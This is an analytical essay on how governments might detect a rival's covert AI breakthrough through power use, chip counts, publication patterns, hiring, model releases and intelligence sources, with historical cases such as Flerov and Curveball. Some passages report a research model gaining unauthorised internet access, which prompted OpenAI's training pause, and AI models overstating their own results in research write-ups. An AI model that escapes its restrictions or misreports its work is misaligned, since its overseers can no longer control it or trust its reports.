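Analysts looking for AI data centres by their electricity use would also find many other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines are perhaps the closest match, since they are also buildings full of computers that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine's capacity is therefore 75 MW, about what a data centre with 75,000 H100-equivalents would draw. The largest can draw 500 MW. A load of 1 MW could belong to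 a big supermarket or a hotel, and the United States has millions of customers with loads of around 0.1 MW.

A foreign government would also have to get hold of the records, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in them. Such plants are now common. By April 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 35 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, although its permits covered only 15. Photographs taken from an aeroplane revealed the extra turbines, and xAI began to remove them after residents complained. It is much more likely that the company was in a hurry for electricity than that it was hiding a surge in AI development, but a Chinese analyst who spotted 20 undeclared turbines at one of the largest AI sites in the world might reasonably have suspected a secret surge.

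Even a correct reading gives only a loose idea of activity, because data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm that machinery is running, including underground. But they have to be close to the site, so they are of little use for searching a country.

### Searching a whole country

Hidden data centres, like breakthroughs, are rare, so even a very accurate search produces mostly false leads. Suppose a country has a million buildings worth checking, and ten of them hide an undeclared AI data centre. A program scans satellite images of them all, flags 90% of the hidden data centres and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and a real program would probably flag more ordinary buildings. This one flags nine hidden data centres and about 1,000 ordinary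 buildings, or about 111 false leads for each real one. To produce only one false lead for each real one, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary building in 111,000.

The analysts then check the electricity records of every building on the list. If the errors in the two methods are independent, and only 1% of ordinary buildings look suspicious in the records, this check would remove about 99% of the false alarms. But buildings that need heavy cooling often use electricity at a steady rate too, so a cold store or chip factory that the program wrongly flagged is much more likely than a randomly chosen building to look suspicious in the records.

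| Check | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Innocent sites per hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| Images and power records, independent errors | 8 | 10 | About 1 |
| Images and power records, 30% of innocent sites pass both | 8 | 300 | 37 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the two methods independent and recommend combining them. This makes sense because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. However, the last row of the table is probably more accurate than the middle one.

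If the country had no hidden data centres, an analyst could still show a minister ten innocent buildings that looked suspicious in both the images and the power records, even if the errors in the two sources were independent.

The search also turns up data centres that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which was by its own account probably too low, partly because it missed Chinese facilities. China alone had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to a report that George Washington University described. An American analyst has to decide which of these, if any, serves a secret project. A Chinese analyst can find American sites more easily, through local permits and press coverage, but has far more of them to explain.

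### Counting chips

Analysts can also start with chip production. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. These companies' sales therefore give a rough world total of AI chips, and company accounts and industry analysts give a fair idea of who bought most of them.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to put the world total at 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They call the units chips, but these are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and a quarter of the world's total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China whom the data don't name, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown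 owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this 3.4 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A cluster that size would nearly match SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's directory by computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But a gap in the accounts is very weak evidence that such a cluster exists. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the group of "Other" owners. The error had inflated that group by around a million H100-equivalents, about the size of the whole gap in which Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret cluster could be hidden.

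Some of the missing chips have been sold but not yet installed. Manufacturers often record a sale when they deliver chips to the company that assembles the servers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that installation can take weeks or months more. An analyst who compares this quarter's sales with this quarter's working data centres will therefore regularly find a shortfall.

Smuggling makes estimates of China's AI computing power even less certain. The United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a large black market has developed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

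Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first estimate started from criminal indictments and newspaper investigations of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which allege a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells, and gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, although some of the same cases appear in both estimates.

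The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have caught between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data do support the view that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

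Hundreds of thousands of hidden chips are poor evidence that China has a covert AI programme, because export controls also lead ordinary companies to buy in secret. A Chinese company that wants the best chips for an ordinary product has to get them from smugglers. One broker in Epoch AI's records was arranging a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances, and another seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The controls have therefore made it harder for the United States to distinguish a covert programme from commercial smuggling.

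China can account for American chips more easily than the United States can account for Chinese ones. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A Chinese analyst can read the earnings reports of the companies that own most of the American share. But American companies buy so much that even an enormous new purchase fits their usual pattern. An analyst who treated large purchases as a warning would raise the alarm every quarter.

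### When a state hides a site

The limits above apply to data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Active concealment weakens all of these signals to some degree. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an outsider could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They admit that the subject needs much more study and that public information is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies can find.

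Concealment makes a year without an alarm less reassuring and an alarm less trustworthy. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a 2% prior, concealment cuts the service's chance of catching a real breakthrough from 90% to 40% and changes nothing else. A year without an alarm then leaves the probability of a breakthrough at about 1.3% instead of 0.2%, while an alarm raises it to only 14% instead of 27%. An alarm is weaker evidence because the hidden project triggers fewer true alarms, while the rival's ordinary factories and cold stores cause as many false ones as before.

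In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the version of the story the group wrote out, the covert project has about 500,000.

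This is a judgement about an imagined agreement, and members of the group had different intuitions about it. It also assumes that the United States competently carries out a demanding set of policies, including some it does not have today. The judgement covers only unambiguous evidence. A diversion of this size might still leave plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as missing shipments or an unexplained building, and a government with a low threshold for acting might respond to it. But such evidence also appears when nobody is diverting anything for a secret project, as has already happened with the black market in chips.

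### Beijing Military City

A large construction project in Beijing shows how ambiguous the evidence can be. The Financial Times reported that China is building a high-security military complex in the south-west of the city, on about 1,500 acres, or ten times the area of the Pentagon. There are signs of underground construction, which satellites can't see into. Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the site could conceal a huge data centre for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, was giving his personal opinion.

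He argues that the site would suit such a project. It has room to expand, and the military's presence would explain the tight security. A nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He adds that a single large campus is better for training a model than several distant ones, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

No public evidence shows large-scale AI computing at the site, as Webster acknowledges after what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review of the usual indicators. He adds that a government committed to a secret programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but by this reasoning finding nothing can hardly count against his suggestion, and an analyst could suspect any large military base in the world.

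Nearly everything Webster points to is what one would expect of a military command centre. Suppose that the size, the guards and the digging would be 95% likely at a site that concealed a data centre and 90% likely at one that was only a headquarters. Seeing all three would then raise the probability of a hidden data centre from 2% to 2.1%. Webster is careful to say "could" and "may", and he recommends no action. The danger is that a government might see a suggestion like his as one item on a list of suspicious sites, without the sentence about the lack of evidence.

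Links between companies and the military are just as ambiguous. The intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, examined 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. They found that 88 had at least one documented tie to the armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. They took this to suggest that the expansion was "intended to serve military objectives from the beginning". But about 90% had no such documented tie, and a builder with army contracts can also build for civilians. By the report's reasoning, a Chinese analyst could suspect most of America's AI computing of serving military ends, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

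### Who is using the chips

Even a correct estimate of a data centre's computing power does not show who is using it. Many large data centres rent their computers out, so the user may be in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers it counted in the United States and 15% in China, but warned that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, rent nearly all the computing power they use, and the arrangements for a particular data centre are often secret.

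Estimates of computing power are very uncertain even for one of the world's best-known laboratories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google's total chip holdings are fairly well known, but outsiders don't know how the company divides them among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its own products, such as search and advertising. A Chinese analyst who used the top of the range would credit DeepMind with two and a half times as much computing power as one who used the bottom, and both figures would be consistent with the published evidence.

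American analysts know even less about how China uses its computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know this without something like the identity checks that banks make on their customers. Such checks would help with chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but they would not cover a state laboratory using its own chips.

Estimates of capacity are more useful for ruling things out. Horinger has about 7% of the computing of Colossus 2, so a government could rule out, for now, a training run there on the scale of the largest American ones. It could be less confident that no one there had found a better algorithm, since researchers can test many new ideas on far fewer chips. It also could not tell from the fans and the substation whether Horinger's chips were training a model or running models for Huawei's customers.

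## Signals from publications, staff and model releases

An analyst trying to learn what a laboratory is doing with its chips can look at what its staff publish, whom it hires, how it guards its work and which models it releases. Most of this evidence is public. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the open scientific literature as part of its checks on nuclear programmes. A state could monitor a rival's AI laboratories in the same way, but it would also need to know what those laboratories publish in an ordinary year.

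### The silence of 1942

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside cause, and announced it in the American journal *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then serving in the air force, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. The American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and the best-known people in the field had stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

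Flerov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission so that Germany could not use them, and by the time he wrote, the US government was paying for a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb.

The inference was strong because Flerov knew how much physicists normally published on fission. They had published nearly a hundred papers in the year after its discovery, and they had no commercial reason to stop. Radar work, the obvious innocent explanation, did not fit the complete disappearance of fission papers. It had drawn many American physicists away from their universities, but that would have reduced publication across most branches of physics.

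Even so, the silence was evidence of a programme, not of a bomb. It began when the American effort was still small, before the first nuclear reactor ran in December 1942. The first test explosion came in July 1945, more than three years after Flerov's letter. A state that planned to attack once its rival had a bomb, and took the silence as proof of one, would have attacked on a false alarm.

People also remember Flerov because he was right. Nobody has counted how often a field went quiet because its researchers lost interest or funding, so his success can't show how often silence misleads.

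### Silence in a competitive industry

Competition gives AI companies an ordinary reason to say little. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, once among the most open of the large laboratories, was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

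AI companies now withhold results so routinely that disclosure is newsworthy. When OpenAI published some internal measurements in November 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called it "great and rare transparency". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

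Anthropic let METR, the organisation whose estimate of its progress moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts, examine confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company with only ordinary improvements to protect would have had the same reason to withhold this evidence, but an analyst in Beijing might well find the redactions alarming.

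Suppose a laboratory with a breakthrough keeps quiet about its methods 95% of the time, and one without a breakthrough does so 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and silence raises a 2% prior probability of a breakthrough to only 2.2%.

A sudden stop by a laboratory that usually publishes would be stronger evidence. DeepSeek, for example, has described its models in long technical papers. If such a company would stop publishing 60% of the time after a breakthrough and 20% of the time without one, its silence would raise the probability of a breakthrough from the same prior of 2% to about 6%. Without a breakthrough, the company might stop because it had begun charging for its best models and copying the secrecy of its American rivals, or because its government had told it to stop giving away useful methods.

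### How much computing an idea needs

A laboratory that publishes nothing might still reveal a new algorithm through the computing power used to develop it, but for many algorithms that trace would be tiny. Scher reports that, in a 2025 study by Barnett, about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A standard AI server holds eight H100 chips.

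As a rule of thumb, 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about a megawatt, so eight would draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. The same threshold, measured as total work, is about 10^21 calculations, which one such server could do in under four days at 40% of its top speed. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable".

A small experiment may not show whether an idea works in a large model. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. Some of the most valuable ideas show their benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations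 and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

A run of 10^25 calculations would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month. The chips would draw about 10 megawatts, around the size at which satellite searches begin to work well. A small secret group could therefore invent a better algorithm without anyone noticing, but would have trouble proving that it worked.

This is less reassuring for a government watching a company like OpenAI or Google. Such a company can test new ideas at scale in known data centres, so there is no new building for a satellite to find. Scher also notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing holds research back, and Davidson thinks that algorithms of this kind would probably do little to prevent an explosion of AI-run research.

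Small experiments can also cause false alarms when their results don't hold up at a larger scale. A researcher may get a spectacular result on one server and tell colleagues about it months before a larger test shows that it was worthless. A foreign government that heard only about the first result could mistake it for a breakthrough, even though the report it received was accurate.

### Hiring and security

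Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can push frontier AI forward, few enough for an intelligence service to follow many of them by name. If thirty well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped appearing at conferences, a foreign analyst would have a clue like the one Flerov had when leading physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

Hiring by itself is a poor guide to whether a company is near a breakthrough. In the summer of 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million. Meta was probably trying to catch up, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring, but a Chinese analyst could have taken the hiring as a sign that it was close to a breakthrough. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division by late August, which the company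 described as ordinary planning.

The freeze could also have looked alarming, because a laboratory that had automated its research would need fewer people. To be consistent, an analyst who counts both a hiring surge and a freeze as warnings must count steady staffing as reassurance, but few frontier laboratories have had that for long.

Tighter security is just as ambiguous. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted its employees' access to sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and moved some of its technology offline. A company would do this to protect a breakthrough, but OpenAI already had valuable models to protect and suspected that DeepSeek had copied from them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. An American analyst might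 suspect that those researchers knew about a secret project, but even without one, Beijing had reason to worry that they would reveal ordinary trade secrets or be detained.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is the closest there has been to a test of whether outsiders can interpret these signals. Many of them did not notice the company's progress at first, and then misunderstood it when they did.

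Much was public beforehand. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls of 2022. DeepSeek described that cluster in a paper in August 2024. In May 2024 its V2 model was cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 20 November it released a preview of R1 that did about as well as OpenAI's ten-week-old o1-preview on some mathematics tests. A week later ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said his problem was the embargo on chips, not money. On 26 December DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, with a detailed technical report.

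R1 came out on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download and a paper explaining the method. Seven days later Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion. According to a passage from The Cipher Brief that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had not taken their research far enough to give a warning, although the most important evidence had been on the internet for two months.

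Much of the shock came from the V3 report's training cost of $5.6 million, which many commentators took as the whole cost of building R1 and compared with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending. The figure covered only the final training run of V3, priced as if DeepSeek had rented the chips. The report said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of the hardware.

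Estimates of DeepSeek's hardware varied widely. Wang, then head of Scale AI, said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several kinds and shared with High-Flyer. It thought about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s, a version made for China with slower connections between chips. Many of the others were H20s, which have only about 15% of an H100's processing power. If all the rest were H20s, the total would be about 25,000 H100-equivalents, half of Wang's figure.

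| Reported cost | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, on 512 H800s |
| $5.6 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 | The final training run of V3, on 2,048 H800s |
| $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | Servers for all the chips thought to be available to DeepSeek |

All three figures could be roughly right, though the largest is more than 5,000 times the smallest. An analyst who judged DeepSeek's efficiency by the $5.6 million figure would have concluded that it had made a huge algorithmic advance, while one who used the $1.6 billion figure would have seen a well-equipped laboratory making good use of its chips.

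Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued soon afterwards that V3 was roughly what one should expect from the normal yearly fall in training costs. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had an interest in playing down its achievement. But he was right to compare V3 with the trend, which few of the people who panicked had done. Even Arnold, seven months later, repeated that R1 had cost considerably less than American frontier models without discussing what the figure left out.

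Suppose Washington had approved a cyberattack to be used if a Chinese company matched American models at a twentieth of the cost. In late January 2025, it could have concluded that this condition had been met, based on a genuine number in a public document, even though the same document contained the correction.

A released model can also suggest more progress than its makers achieved on their own. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's models for training, a practice called distillation. A laboratory that does this can improve quickly without discovering anything, and it may slow down once it catches up with the model it copied.

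### OpenAI's loss record

The American laboratories produced a harder case on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, Raschka explains, researchers give a model words such as "I really like" and check what probability it gave to the actual next word, perhaps "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability and average the results over a large amount of text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions.

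OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February, 7.1 times as fast. In the nine months between the break and the paper's publication, progress at the new rate would have matched more than five years at the old one.

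Nobody outside the company could have seen this curve at the time. If the break did mark the start of AI-run research, a Chinese analyst relying on the curve would have detected it nine months late.

But the break may have a more ordinary cause. A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. The slow progress before the break supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A sevenfold speedup is easier to achieve when earlier progress was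 that slow.

The break may be partly due to how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, but that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't easily explain a break in 2026. The sample of code was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. With so few models after the break, the result depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is about four to ten times the old rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

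Tests of finished models show no such break. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own index changed direction at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem. A company can raise its models' test scores by improving this skill while their loss hardly changes.

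An AI company's models can become much more capable without a drop in pretraining loss, as happened at OpenAI. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. A spy who had stolen OpenAI's loss curve in 2025 would have reported no progress during one of the company's largest advances.

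Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers some corroboration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, which again suggests that OpenAI was catching up. The companies used different text, so an analyst can't compare the curves directly.

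The other evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is open to a similar objection. METR attributed most of the doubling in the company's pace since October 2025 to AI doing research. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes a reply to METR, observes that OpenAI's pace of progress had doubled in much the same way in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic may simply have reached the same stage a year later. METR concedes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

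If people with access to confidential records can't agree on the cause, a foreign analyst with only the published version should not be confident either. Suppose a break like OpenAI's is 60% likely if AI has taken over the company's research and 30% likely if it has not. A Chinese analyst who initially put the probability of a takeover at 30% should then raise it to 46%. That is reason to look harder, but an analyst who concluded that AI had taken over would still have about an even chance of being wrong.

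### A laboratory that stops work

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

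Without that explanation, a foreign analyst who learned of the pause would have had to consider several causes. The company might have had a hardware fault or needed the chips for paying customers. It might also have finished training a model good enough to do research and switched its computing power to running that model. In that case, the pause would be the beginning of the breakthrough, and a government waiting for training to resume would lose the time it had left to respond.

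The explanation leaves some doubt. A hostile reader could argue that a model able to get past its restrictions must be unusually capable, and that OpenAI then sealed off its training as a government would seal off a weapons project. But safety researchers have long asked companies to adopt the same measures, so treating them as signs of a breakthrough would penalize a laboratory for being careful.

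OpenAI's later models are better evidence than the pause. They should improve unusually fast if the company switched to automated research in September, but at about the earlier pace, perhaps after a short delay, if it was dealing with a safety problem. It would take months to find out which had happened.

### Claims of success

Laboratories can also be wrong about their own progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported a test in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

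Two newer models came closer to solving the task, but they already contained knowledge of the human method. A company that tested its latest model on a published discovery could easily mistake such knowledge for the ability to make discoveries.

Overstated write-ups matter more as AI does more of the research. A laboratory might run 1,000 AI-led projects, of which one produces a major advance. If the models wrongly report a major advance in 2% of the others, the laboratory's files will contain about 20 false claims for every true one. Its staff can rule out the false ones by repeating the experiments. A foreign government that obtained one of the reports would know it was authentic but might not check whether it was correct.

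Executives' predictions are even weaker evidence. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. He may be right, and he has seen data that outsiders have not. But executives also want to attract investors and promote policies, and some may boast deliberately. An analyst whose prior came from public forecasts has probably already counted such predictions.

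The same caution applies to Chinese laboratories, which talk openly about models that train themselves. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes the "self-evolution" of R1-Zero, an experimental version of the model. MiniMax said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development. An American official reading either description in translation could think it refers to the automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter.

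In R1-Zero's case the meaning was much narrower. The model practised mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and gradually learned to write longer and better solutions. People designed the learning algorithm, chose the problems and decided when to stop. MiniMax's claim is closer to the red line because it concerns help with research itself, but American companies make similar claims about their own models. To judge either claim, an analyst would need to know which decisions the human researchers had stopped making.

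## Reports from defectors, spies and intercepted messages

Someone who works in an AI laboratory may know which decisions its researchers have handed over to AI, whether a promising result held up in a second test, and what the company's leaders plan to do next. Satellites cannot photograph any of this, but people talk and write about it, so an outsider can learn it from a spy, a defector or an intercepted message. No other evidence can show a government so directly what a rival laboratory has achieved or intends.

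Defectors have exposed secret weapons programmes before. Powell (2003) recalled in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* that inspectors found no nuclear weapons programme when they first searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991. He said a defector's information then revealed one that had cost several billion dollars. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Iraq soon admitted that it had made biological weapons agents in bulk.

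In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways to check that a state is keeping an agreement on AI, including whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. They say it is unclear how well these three work. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Curveball

The best-documented failure of this kind also comes from Iraq. Official inquiries in Britain in 2004 and the United States in 2005 traced it in detail.

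Early in 2000 the United States began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and sent their accounts to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which had distributed almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories to evade UN inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, he described seven production units, three of them already in use, and named six sites and several of the engineers. He also said that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers.

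American analysts found the source's story plausible because it was detailed and technically sound, and because UN inspectors had earlier found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. But the Germans would not let the Americans question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check who he was. Its officers thought their job was to pass on his reports, and they left the analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether a factory like the one he described would work, but they had no way to find out whether he had ever seen one.

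Doubts about Curveball arose almost at once. In May 2000 an American officer met him for a medical check to see whether he had been exposed to the germs he described, but the result was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took at one site. The analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, an explanation that could be used to dismiss any photograph that contradicted him.

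In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn a German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that the Germans would deny this in public.

Two CIA officials argued over Curveball's reliability at a heated meeting in December 2002. One, who oversaw relations with the German service, said that his reports had improved suspiciously over time, then stopped once he had permission to stay in Germany. She also thought that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. The other, an analyst of Iraq's biological weapons, replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's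 view prevailed.

### How one source came to look like four

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies declared with high confidence that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, and attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. Four people had reported on the factories, but some had provided far more information than others.

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What happened to them |
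|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | One, in early 2002 | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | One | The American inquiry called it problematic but published few details |

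The third man's report stayed in circulation after the warning because the agency never withdrew it. To avoid using it, analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that the report came from him. Within two months they were using it again. An official who knew of the warning attended the meetings at which the CIA checked Powell's speech, but didn't realise that one passage relied on this man.

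On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile factories and cited three other sources as confirming the account. According to the American inquiry, nobody had told him that one of the four was a known fabricator or that CIA officers had serious doubts about the eyewitness. The officials involved disagree about who warned whom. One says he mentioned the problem to the CIA's director by telephone the night before the speech, but the director denies it.

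A copied report adds no evidence, but these men do not seem to have copied one another. The American inquiry found no sign that the exile group had coached Curveball. But they all had an audience that wanted to hear about Iraqi weapons and could offer asylum or influence. The idea of mobile production was also no secret, since UN inspectors had reported in January 1999 that Iraq once considered it. Sources who lie independently can therefore agree, and an analyst who checks only whether they have met will mistake their agreement for corroboration.

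The British government also thought it had a second source. In September 2002 a trusted agent passed on a report from a new contact about mobile fermentation equipment. The contact said the equipment was supposedly for making protein, for instance as animal feed, and did not connect it with weapons. The government's published dossier nevertheless treated the report as corroboration. British officers could not question Curveball until after the war, when they learned that the factories he described would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep well. This undercut the claim that Iraq was building up stocks, but the summaries the officers had received left it out.

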